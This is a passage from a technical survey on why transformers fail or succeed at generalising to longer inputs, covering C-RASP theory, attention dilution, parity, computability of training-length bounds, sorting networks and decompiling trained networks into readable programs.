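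Another experiment is relevant to Marcus's argument about digits that never vary in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether 20 binary digits are all 1s, using only training strings whose last five digits were 1s. It was right on every test string with a 0 among those five. The shortest program for this task searches the whole string for a 0, and an instruction to ignore the last five digits would make it longer.

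A task with a short RASP-L program would count against the conjecture if transformers kept failing on it at longer lengths despite varied training data. But nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough. For example, addition with index hints and the answer in ordinary order has a RASP-L program, though a long one. Networks trained on random sums failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues then made long carries as common as short ones in training, and the networks succeeded. They had predicted this success, but they could have blamed the data again if the networks had failed. With the answer reversed, which makes the program much shorter, most networks trained on more than 40 digits got the long carries right without this change.

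They also suggest the converse, that transformers fail on tasks without a short program. One clear success on such a task would refute this, but RASP-L is not defined precisely enough to prove that a task has no short program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions the original claim, that transformers succeed on tasks with a short program. It argues that a small network might find such a program by chance, but a large one with random starting weights would probably mix many computations together, so a short solution is not necessarily easy to learn.

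### A theorem about an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. C-RASP programs can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. The three-line majority program is therefore already a C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP so that programs can also use facts about position that repeat regularly, such as whether a position is even, and look a fixed number of places back.

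No C-RASP program can compute parity. When a program without information about position reads a string of n 1s, and n is large enough, every count either stays fixed or grows by the same amount with each new digit. A comparison between such counts can change its result only once as n grows, so from some length on the program gives the same answer whether n is odd or even. Knowing which positions are even would help with this string, but not with one where a suitable number of 0s between the 1s puts every 1 at the same kind of position (all even, for example).

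The theorem concerns a learner that no one could build. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity among all those that are exactly right on every string of up to n/2 tokens. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the size and numerical precision of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n tokens, twice the length the learner has seen.

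The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many procedures. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long. For this to work, precision must count toward complexity. A majority switch at 0.505, for example, takes more binary digits to write down than one at 0.5. If precision didn't count, there would always be another wrong switch even closer to 0.5, and no finite set of strings could rule them all out.

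Real training differs from this because a network sees only a tiny sample of the roughly two quadrillion binary strings of up to 50 digits, and gradient descent need not find the least complex solution. The theorem holds in the limit and gives no value for N₀. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) summarises later work proving that no algorithm can compute such bounds for C-RASP in general. The theorem also leaves open whether networks must fail on tasks that have no C-RASP program.

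The experiments are better evidence about ordinary transformers. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. For the languages, the network had to predict at every step which symbols could come next. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy at up to 100 tokens, so only the lengths from 101 to 150 are a clean test.

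One of the four failures was on a task that looks trivial. The network reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s and has to track whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. A person would only have to remember the latest 0 or 1. C-RASP predicted the results better than several standard measures of a language's complexity did, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for such questions.

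### Copying by content and by position

Huang and colleagues proved that their theorem doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings. In the networks it describes, the second half of a text can receive only about C log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the number of tokens in the first half and C is fixed for each network. Increasing N from a thousand to a million doubles this limit, but copying the longer string requires a thousand times as much information.

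A transformer can copy a string by matching content or by matching position. To match content, it finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and writes the token that came next. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. This method works if all tokens are distinct, but it can fail when tokens repeat. In 0 1 1 0 1 0, for example, the pair 0 1 is followed once by 1 and once by 0, so the pair alone doesn't determine the next token. To match position, the transformer reads the seventh input token when it writes the seventh output token. This fails beyond the training size for the same reason as in addition, because the distance between the two tokens depends on the length of the string.

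In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both methods. They trained transformers on random binary strings of up to 100 digits. The networks copied new random strings perfectly but did badly on strings with many more of one digit than the other, which contain more repeated runs. Fewer than one in 300 random strings of 100 digits contain the same run of 20 digits twice, so a network that matches long enough runs makes almost no errors on random strings. When Wen and colleagues trained on the unbalanced strings instead, the networks copied every kind of string almost perfectly at the training lengths, but failed on longer strings with all of the usual positional encodings. They also proved that a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy by position over a long range, so the failure comes from the method that training finds.

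Commercial models have the same weaknesses. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had to copy binary strings of roughly 128 to 4,096 tokens and turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%, even though all the inputs fit easily into the models' context windows. In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens to make a string 1,000 tokens long, then changed some tokens at random. The models miscopied the string more often when more of the repetition remained.

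Their remedy resembles position coupling. They give each token a row and a column, starting a new row at each line break, so that matching input and output tokens share a column. A one-layer network with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 digits, copied strings more than 1,000 times longer without error. The encoding needs a line break between the input and the copy, but a variant that learns where rows begin works without one.

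### How attention thins out

As the input gets longer, attention gives less weight to the right token, even if that token still has the highest score. Attention turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If the right token scores 5 points higher than each of the others, its weight among n tokens is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 94% for 10 tokens and 13% for 1,000. To keep the weight steady, the gap between the scores has to grow with the logarithm of n. Huang and colleagues multiply all scores by log n in their idealised transformers for this reason.

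Matching by position has another problem, because the gap between the best score and the next shrinks as the string gets longer. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) analysed a head that finds tokens by rotary encoding with a single frequency in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. Each position corresponds to an angle on a circle, and the score is highest where the angles match. With n positions on one circle, the closest two are at most 2π/n apart, so the best score can exceed the next by no more than about 2π²/n². That is about 0.2 for 10 positions and 0.002 for 100. A head that matches symbols doesn't have to fit the positions onto a circle, and its gap can stay the same at any length if the encoding rotates slowly enough or not at all.

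To test this, they trained the same kind of transformer on two tasks that differ mainly in how the network finds the next item. In the number task, each number is how many places the network must go back. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the pair to visit next. They then lengthened the inputs with extra tokens that the network could ignore. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training size. The network barely generalised on the number task.

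When tested on single-step versions without reasoning, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar difference. At 100 tokens, all three were right more than 65% of the time on letters and less than 10% on numbers. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same, because these models have many heads in each layer and their training data is unknown.

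Thinning also shrinks attention's output. If a head averages n unrelated tokens, the variance of the result is 1/n of a single token's, so an input 100 times longer gives an output about a tenth as large. Later layers then receive smaller signals than they did in training. Li, Boduljak and Zhou measured this decline even in frontier models of the time (*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, 2025). They added layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard spread, directly after attention. This improved accuracy on longer inputs in two tasks, finding the largest item and looking up an entry in a dictionary.

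Rescaling reduced the mismatch with training but did not remove it. It also can't undo the mixing. If the right token makes up 13% of the average, it still makes up 13% of the larger vector.

### Parity in small steps

A scratchpad turns parity into a chain of easy steps. Before answering, the network reads the 1s in order and writes after each one whether the count so far is even or odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and on whether there is another 1, so the network never has to distinguish an average of 0.500 from 0.501. Writing one token at a time in effect gives the transformer a loop, which its fixed number of layers doesn't provide.

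Zhou, Bradley and colleagues labelled the digits with index hints, as in addition, and had the network write its steps on a scratchpad. For 0 0 1 1 0 with labels a to e, the network writes "+ c − d +", where plus means an even number of 1s so far and minus means an odd number. After training on strings of up to 30 digits, some networks were perfect at 50 digits, and after training on up to 40, all were. This is a modest extension, but the same kind of network without a scratchpad couldn't learn the training strings. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) keeps the steps inside the network by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems.

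Intermediate steps don't always help. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues added a scratchpad to the task of finding the most frequent token, accuracy on longer strings fell, because the steps were harder to produce than the answer. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained language models to judge statements in logic true or false, either directly or after writing out a proof, and tested them on statements with longer proofs than those in training. Writing the proof helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs. But on a narrow family of statements based on the pigeonhole principle, which have very long proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly. Many of the models that wrote proofs never reached an answer.

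### Networks that keep a running state

A recurrent network can keep the running parity in its internal state without outputting intermediate results. It needs only two states, one for even and one for odd. It switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent designs. One was the LSTM, which dates from 1997. The other was a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current token. The task was to add numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m, so parity is the case m = 2. They searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. For parity with strings of up to 20 digits, the numbers of examples were:

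| What the network learns to output | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| All running sums, after reading the string | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| The running sum at each digit | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The transformer failed to learn from final answers even when trained on nearly all of the roughly two million possible strings. The recurrent networks had trouble when they had to write the running sums after reading the whole string, because they then had to recall every digit from a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at the string.

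Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much training at one length helps at another. They added up the examples needed to train a separate network for each length, then divided that total by the number needed to train one network on all the lengths. A ratio above 1 means that training on all the lengths together takes fewer examples. For sums modulo 5, transformers that wrote out the running sums after the input scored 0.28, so a single network needed about three and a half times as many examples as the separate networks combined. Both recurrent designs scored well above 1, except when they had to write the sums after the input.

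At twice the training length, the transformers stayed at chance in every format, while recurrent networks that output the running sum at each digit were nearly always right. The transformers may have failed partly because they used the GPT-2 design, whose learned position vectors stay untrained beyond the training length. They also lacked the labels that helped Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' networks track positions. Neither point explains the poor sharing between lengths, because those tests used only lengths the networks had trained on.

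A state made of real numbers can still drift, since a small error at one step carries over to the next. The network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a local update and includes a step meant to remove such errors before they build up. After training on running parity for strings of 16 digits, it remained perfectly accurate on strings of up to a million digits, using one update per digit plus one at the end.

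## How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner succeeds on any task with a C-RASP program once its training strings are long enough, but their theorem doesn't specify that length. Someone who has trained a network on strings of up to 50 digits therefore can't use it to check whether 50 is enough. There is a way to calculate a sufficient length for some kinds of rule, but not for the full range of rules that C-RASP can express, and the reason has more to do with the rules than with neural networks.

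### Rules that agree on every short string

One rule for strings of a's and b's accepts any string with at least 15 a's, and another rejects every string. The two rules agree on all 32,767 strings of up to 14 letters and first differ on the string of 15 a's. A learner trained only on strings of up to 14 letters can't tell the rules apart, even if it was trained on every such string.

The length complexity of the set of rules whose descriptions have size c or less is the smallest n such that any two different rules in the set disagree on some string of up to n letters. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, proved that this is exactly the training length that the best possible learner needs. With shorter strings, two different rules can fit the same data, and the learner can't tell which is right. If the learner sees every string of up to n letters, it can find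 the right rule by choosing the simplest one that fits.

The required length depends heavily on how one describes the rules. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, changes state as it reads each letter, and accepts or rejects a string based on its final state. Chen and colleagues show that strings of up to 2c − 2 letters are enough to single out any rule among those that automata with up to c states can describe. Parity needs two states, so the seven strings of at most two digits single it out, but no C-RASP program can express it.

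Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner that always picks the simplest rule fitting its examples will eventually find the right one, for any collection of rules that a computer can list. But the examples aren't enough to determine when this has happened. If the answer is "no" for every string of up to 14 letters, the rules "never", "at least 15 a's" and "at least 1,000 a's" all fit. Determining when to stop requires a limit on the size of the true rule and a way to calculate from that limit how long the training strings must be.

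### When a program can calculate the length

Chen and colleagues prove that a program can calculate an upper bound on length complexity if and only if a program can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule.

Suppose a program calculates a bound N for rules of size up to c. We can then check whether two such rules are the same by trying both on every string of up to N letters. There are finitely many of these strings, and if the rules agree on all of them, they agree on longer strings too.

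Now suppose instead that a program can decide whether two rules are the same. We can then list the finitely many rules of size up to c and keep every pair that differs. For each pair, we try strings in order of length until the two rules give different answers, which must eventually happen. The longest string needed for any pair gives the length complexity.

For some kinds of rule, no program can calculate a bound on how long the training strings must be. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, are one example, because no program can decide for every pair of them whether they describe the same strings. Their length complexity is still a definite number at each grammar size, but it grows faster than any function a program can calculate.

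### Programs with one or two layers

Chen and colleagues also found bounds for the smallest C-RASP programs. These one-layer programs accept a string of n binary digits, m of them 1s, if a·m − b·n − d > 0, where a, b and d are whole numbers with absolute value at most T. For majority, a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. A training length of order T² is enough for these programs.

The reason is easy to see when d is 0. The program compares the share of 1s, m/n, with the fraction b/a. Two different fractions with denominators of at most T are at least 1/T² apart, so some string of just over T² digits has a share of 1s between them. A much shorter string is often enough. The faulty majority rule that switches at 0.505 has a = 200 and b = 101, so T² is 40,000, but it already differs from true majority at 101 digits.

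The two-layer programs first apply K tests of this kind at every position, with d = 0. They then compare a weighted count of the positions that pass with a multiple of the string's length. For these programs, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2026) studies transformers directly. One of its bounds covers one-layer networks that round their numbers, and another covers networks of up to two layers with exact arithmetic. Both require that a small change in the input to the layers after attention never causes a sudden jump in their output.

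The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues have no constants, so they can't check that a string never has more than four open brackets at once. The condition on jumps seems to prevent a network from testing whether two counts are exactly equal. With constants and exact equality tests, two layers are enough to make the required training length impossible to calculate.

### An equation written as a string

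Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* using Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as x² = 61y² + 1. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution.

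They first break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. In the string, the number of times a letter occurs gives the value of a variable. The program can check an addition by comparing counts at the end of the string. It can't multiply two counts, so the string has to set out a multiplication as repeated addition. For 2 × 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability, the string is:

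```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's. Every group must have as many z's as x's, but the program counts only from the start of the string, so it can't count the z's in a single group. The capital Z's therefore cancel the z's of earlier groups. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal.

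The full string has one section for each small equation, with a separator between sections. The program checks that each variable has the same value in every section. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects all strings, so it is the same rule as "never". A procedure that could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. No procedure can do this, so by the result of Chen and colleagues, no program can calculate a bound on the training length.

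Even an equation that mathematicians know how to solve, such as x² = 61y² + 1, can require very long strings. Its smallest solution in whole numbers with y above 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A string that spells out a solution needs one letter for each unit of x², so a program that looks for such a solution gives the same answer as "never" until the strings are more than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters long.

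The theorem applies to transformers that don't round inside attention, so a head can average over any number of tokens. If a network also rounds its attention weights to a fixed number of bits, a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, and the network can count only up to some limit. For these fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues did find a computable bound, which grows exponentially with the network's size and precision.

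They also proved that a bound for the whole class can't grow more slowly than that. The rule "exactly 1,000,000 a's" shows why. The number in the rule takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the shortest string the rule accepts has a million letters, and each further digit roughly doubles that length.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

All these theorems concern the hardest pair of rules of a given size. Short training strings are enough for a particular rule if it differs from its simpler competitors on short strings, as some rules may. The impossibility result shows that no single program can calculate a safe length for every C-RASP rule, but it might still be possible to calculate a safe length for a particular rule, such as majority.

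Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why trained transformers always get worse on long enough inputs. The connection seems weak, because the networks of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues fell to chance on addition only five tokens past the training size, for reasons unrelated to hidden Diophantine equations.

The size of the shortest program that solves a task may be a better guide to how long the training strings must be for ordinary tasks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* applies this idea to parity with a cap k on the number of a's, an awkward case for C-RASP. A C-RASP program can solve this task by listing every even number up to k, so the idealised learner must eventually succeed, but transformers fail even when k is 50. The list makes the program's size proportional to k. By comparison, a program for the rule "more than k a's" needs only the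 digits of k, so its size grows with log k.

The paper proves that, for fixed-precision rules and one-layer C-RASP, the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size. This bound is exponential in k for capped parity but polynomial in k for counting. In the paper's experiments, networks generalised almost perfectly on counting but failed on capped parity at moderate k. These results fit the theory but don't confirm it, because the theorem gives only an upper bound and capped parity might need fewer strings.

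The earlier limit was far higher because it included every string up to a length exponential in the rule's size. If a rule of size 10 needs all strings of up to 2¹⁰ letters, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ strings. The new limit is lower because it includes only strings with a short compressed form, such as "a, repeated a million times".

### A few long strings or many short ones

A fixed amount of training data can contain either more strings or longer ones. More strings of the same length may not help. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 500. They generalised on languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the others, whether they were trained on 10,000 strings or 100,000.

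*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a formula that covers both the number of training strings and their length. The formula is for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding, which behave like automata that never return to a state they have left. Running the trained network alongside a network that computes the correct rule, and recording whether they have disagreed yet, gives another automaton of this kind. On any string, it changes state at most C times, where C depends on the two networks.

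If the two networks disagree on any string, every letter of the shortest such string must change the state, because deleting a letter that didn't would leave a shorter string on which they still disagree. That string therefore has at most C letters, so networks that agree on all strings of up to C letters agree on all strings.

Random strings usually need to be longer than C to be informative, because many of their letters leave the state unchanged. Until the automaton reaches a state it can't leave, at least one letter of the alphabet moves it on. Suppose the learner has fitted N random strings of up to K letters. Henry and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

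ρB / (N · a_C(K)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of training strings |
| K | Greatest length of a training string |
| s | Number of letters in the alphabet |
| C | Upper limit on the number of state changes |
| a_C(K) | Chance of at least C heads in K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/s |
| ρ | s/(s − 1), a correction for training strings shorter than K |
| B | Amount of information needed to single out the correct rule |

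B is roughly the number of weights that must take particular values, multiplied by the logarithm of how many values a weight can take, plus a small term that depends on how certain one wants to be that the bound holds.

The ratio B/N is a familiar bound on the error at the training length. Some disagreements appear only at lengths greater than K, but at least a fraction a_C(K) of all disagreements appear by length K. Dividing the error at length K by a_C(K) therefore gives a bound on the error at all greater lengths.

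For the rule "at least 15 a's", the coin is the alphabet itself. Only an a brings the string closer to 15, and half of all random letters are a's. With s = 2 and C = 15, the formula gives:

| Training length K | Chance that a string is informative, a_C(K) | Strings needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Letters needed, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 20 | 2% | 48 | 966 |
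| 25 | 21% | 4.7 | 118 |
| 30 | 57% | 1.7 | 52 |
| 40 | 96% | 1.04 | 42 |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 60 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 cuts the number of strings by a factor of about 19,000. Doubling it again to 60 removes less than half of the remaining strings and slightly increases the total number of letters, which is lowest at a length of 37. Henry and colleagues generally recommend a length near s · C, which is 30 here, and prove that this brings the error bound within a factor of two of the best possible for the same budget.

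The factor of 19,000 compares two guarantees, and the one for short strings is very loose. If B is 100 and the target error is 1%, the formula gives 655 million strings at length 15 and about 35,000 at length 30. But there are only 65,535 different strings of up to 15 letters, and a learner that fits all of them is right at every length. Seeing them all takes about 765,000 random draws on average, which is still about 22 times the number the formula gives for length 30.

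Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent on three families of tasks. Depending on the task, the network had to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, detect whether a string had enough alternating blocks of a's and b's, or identify which letters had earlier followed the current one. They counted only runs that got every training string right. Tasks that only a larger network can express generally required longer training strings, and more of them. The size of the trained network had less effect, although extra layers clearly hurt on the alphabet task.

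In tests at five times the training length, training on fewer but longer strings usually gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens. The alphabet task, which asks whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet, shows why. Only about one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings contains all 15 letters, so a few hundred such strings would almost certainly include no positive example, and a network could fit them by always answering no. About 80% of random 62-letter strings contain all 15.

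### What the formula assumes

Much of the advantage of long strings comes from drawing them at random. Someone who knows the task can instead add informative strings by hand, such as a string of 15 a's or one that contains each letter once. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did something similar when they made long carries as common as short ones. The formula extends to some other ways of drawing strings, such as those in which every letter always has at least a small chance of coming next. The formula is most useful when nobody knows which inputs are informative, but it bounds only the average error on random strings, so a network could still fail on every structured input of some rare kind.

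Leaving out positional encodings removes a major cause of failure in addition and copying. Henry and colleagues extend their result to attention heads that attend to only the last few tokens, but the guarantee weakens quickly. For a two-layer network with a two-letter alphabet and heads that look back one token, the guaranteed chance of progress falls from 1/2 per letter to 1/8 per block of three letters.

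The learner in the main result, Guess & Check, draws all the weights at random until they fit the training strings. This is impractical for large networks, but it stands in for a suspected tendency of gradient descent to find rules that many settings of the weights carry out. Without this assumption, the learner can be any that fits all the training strings, but B must then include every weight in the trained network. For 5 million weights of 16 bits each, B is about 55 million. An error of 1% would then take 11 billion strings, whatever their length, whereas the experiments typically used 256.

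The formula for the threshold C contains constants that become enormous at the precision of ordinary training. Henry and colleagues therefore use the theory to predict how the length and number of training strings trade off, rather than to calculate a safe training length for any real network. Fixed precision also excludes the majority task, on which transformers generalise well in practice. Majority belongs to a larger class, C-RASP, for which no program can calculate a bound.

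## Sorting, and reading the learned algorithm from the weights

Two networks with the same design and the same training data can sort short lists perfectly by different methods, only one of which works on longer lists. Tests on short random lists can't tell such networks apart, but looking inside them sometimes can. For small networks, this may even produce a program that a person can read. The program is only evidence about the network it came from, and the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers compared the two.

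### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 256. Each network reads the list and then writes the numbers from smallest to largest. At each step, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. One attention layer can do this if its scores are highest for numbers just above the current one. The networks had two attention layers, with one head each, and no positional encoding. They trained on the same lists in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

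All the trained networks sorted random lists of 16 perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each one and tested it again. This kind of test, called ablation, shows whether a network depends on the missing part. Nearly every network either still sorted every list or got almost none right. Removing the first attention layer instead broke all of them.

The networks that don't need the second attention layer use a single-stage method. Their first attention layer spreads most of its weight over the next number and a few larger ones, and later layers pick out the right one. In the two-stage networks, both attention layers help find the next number. When the gap to the next number is average, the first layer attends most to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second layer about 99.5%. The two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up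 to the maximum of 256 numbers, but the single-stage networks got steadily worse as the lists grew.

### Longer lists are more crowded

If a list contains K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for 16 numbers, about 4 for 64 numbers and exactly 1 for 256. Sorting a longer list takes more steps, and the steps are harder because neighbouring numbers are closer together.

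A shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, has the same small gaps in a list of only 16. The single-stage networks couldn't sort such lists, but the two-stage networks could. Only about one random list in 4 × 10²² is a complete run, and each network trained on about 250 million lists.

More than 60% of random 16-number lists contain at least one pair of consecutive integers, and the single-stage networks sort those lists correctly, so a single small gap can't be the whole problem. The difficulty is more likely that many numbers lie just above the current one and all get some attention. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer of a single-stage network gave an average of 8.7 numbers more than 4% of its weight each, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

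Two-stage networks seem to divide the task between their attention layers. When the next number is only 1 higher than the current one, most of these networks can find it without the second layer, but that layer matters more as the gap grows. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and the chosen one.

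Training on longer lists exposes networks to crowding, and single-stage networks trained on 64 numbers handled complete runs perfectly. However, every network failed on gaps above some size, and that size shrank as the training lists got longer, because large gaps became rare.

### Choosing the method in advance

As in the toy model of the mean, the starting weights determine which of several equally accurate rules training finds, but here they can be chosen so that training finds the better one. With numbers from 1 to 128 and starting weights of the same typical size in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger, all 100 did, and when the first layer's were 20% larger, none did. The layer with larger weights probably gets larger gradients early in training, so it learns to do the task first.

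Ablation works as a test here only because someone had already found out what its result means for this design. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, they found networks that sorted longer lists well without needing the second attention layer. A list of consecutive integers tests for this weakness more directly, but only someone who already knew about the weakness would think to try it.

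### Finding the smallest number

The pattern reverses when the task is to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096. Training again produces both types of network, but the single-stage ones do better on longer lists. Two-stage networks fail when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They handle repeated numbers, which the sorting task didn't allow, better than single-stage networks do. Repeats are probably hard because the weights of all the copies add up, which dilutes attention just as a longer input does.

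In both tasks, how well a method generalised depended on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common as lists grow. The sorting result contradicts the common expectation that simpler solutions generalise better, if "simpler" means using fewer layers, while the minimum result agrees with it. The sorting result is weaker evidence against the RASP-L conjecture, which measures simplicity by program length and requires varied training data, because these networks trained on lists of a single length.

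### Turning weights into a program

Ablation shows which layers a network needs, but not what they compute. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that converts a trained transformer into a readable program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that computes attention weights the way a transformer does.

The first step rewrites the whole network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at every position, so that vector is a sum of contributions from the tokens, their positions and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. An attention score is a product of two such sums, and multiplying it out gives a sum of simpler terms. One term, for example, depends only on the current token and the token it attends to. All of that term's values fit in a table with one row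 and one column per token, which is much easier to read than the original weights.

Layer normalisation makes a network harder to translate into a program, because the spread it divides by differs between inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the spread with almost no effect on the network's output. They prove that if the replacement has no effect at all, the program computes exactly the same function as the network. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent token in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

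The second step removes lines that make little difference. The method replaces a line's result with a constant, which carries no information about the input, and measures how much the output changes. An optimiser decides which lines to keep, balancing agreement with the network against the length of the program. It removes large groups of lines first, so the method never has to write out all 16 million. Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which calculate each token's share of the string and choose the largest.

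In the last step, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with ready-made operations, such as "attend to the previous position". This worked for 34% of the attention tables and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the others by looking at their values.

A program passes if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. Answers count as the same only if they match at every position on which the network was scored in training. The method selects the shortest program that passes.

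### A sorting program

In words, the program from a sorting network is:

```
weights = attention from the current number to each number
mix     = each number's share of the total weight
next    = the number with the largest share, or "stop" if none stands out
```

For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the marker at the end of the list attends most to the smallest number, so the program first writes 4. From 4, the attention table gives the highest scores to numbers just above it and lower scores to those further away. The mix is mostly 9, with some 10 and 15, and the last line selects 9. The program then writes 10 and 15 in the same way. No number is larger than 15, so attention spreads out almost evenly and the program stops.

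A readable program lets us check far more lists than anyone could test. The numbers run from 1 to 150, so the attention table has 22,500 entries. Suppose the scores in every row fall steadily above the current number and are much lower for all numbers up to and including it. Then the right number has the largest share in every possible list, which covers more than 10⁴⁵ sets of numbers. The program's last line would need a separate check, because a crowded list also makes the shares more even.

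One of the sorting networks that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled has a single layer with one head, yet it sorted lists of 51 to 150 numbers perfectly. The gaps between numbers can explain why it succeeded where the single-stage networks failed. It was trained on lists of up to 50 numbers between 1 and 150, and the longest of these have an average gap of only about 3. Its accuracy on lists of up to 50 numbers was slightly lower, at 97.8%, perhaps because the shortest lists have the largest gaps.

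### Which networks they could decompile

In the main experiments, the networks trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The table counts a network as successful on longer inputs if its accuracy was at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Decompiled, of those that succeeded on longer inputs | Decompiled, of those that failed on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 13 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
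| Simple formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Ten of the 18 failures on algorithmic tasks were snapshots taken before training finished. The pattern was also less clear when Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight tasks. The method failed to decompile at least three networks that succeeded on longer inputs, and it decompiled at least three that did not succeed on them.

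Failure to decompile a network doesn't prove that it has no algorithm. For strings of nested brackets, the method worked on the networks for maximum nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, although the network for depth 3 made no errors at any length tested. In that case, no constant could replace the spread in layer normalisation.

Sometimes a failure to decompile a network may be a useful warning. One network had to track whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0, a task with no C-RASP program. It was perfect on strings of up to 150 symbols, but the method couldn't decompile it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suspect their test was too easy. If the last 0 or 1 is usually only a few places back, a network can do well without being able to look past a long run of 2s.

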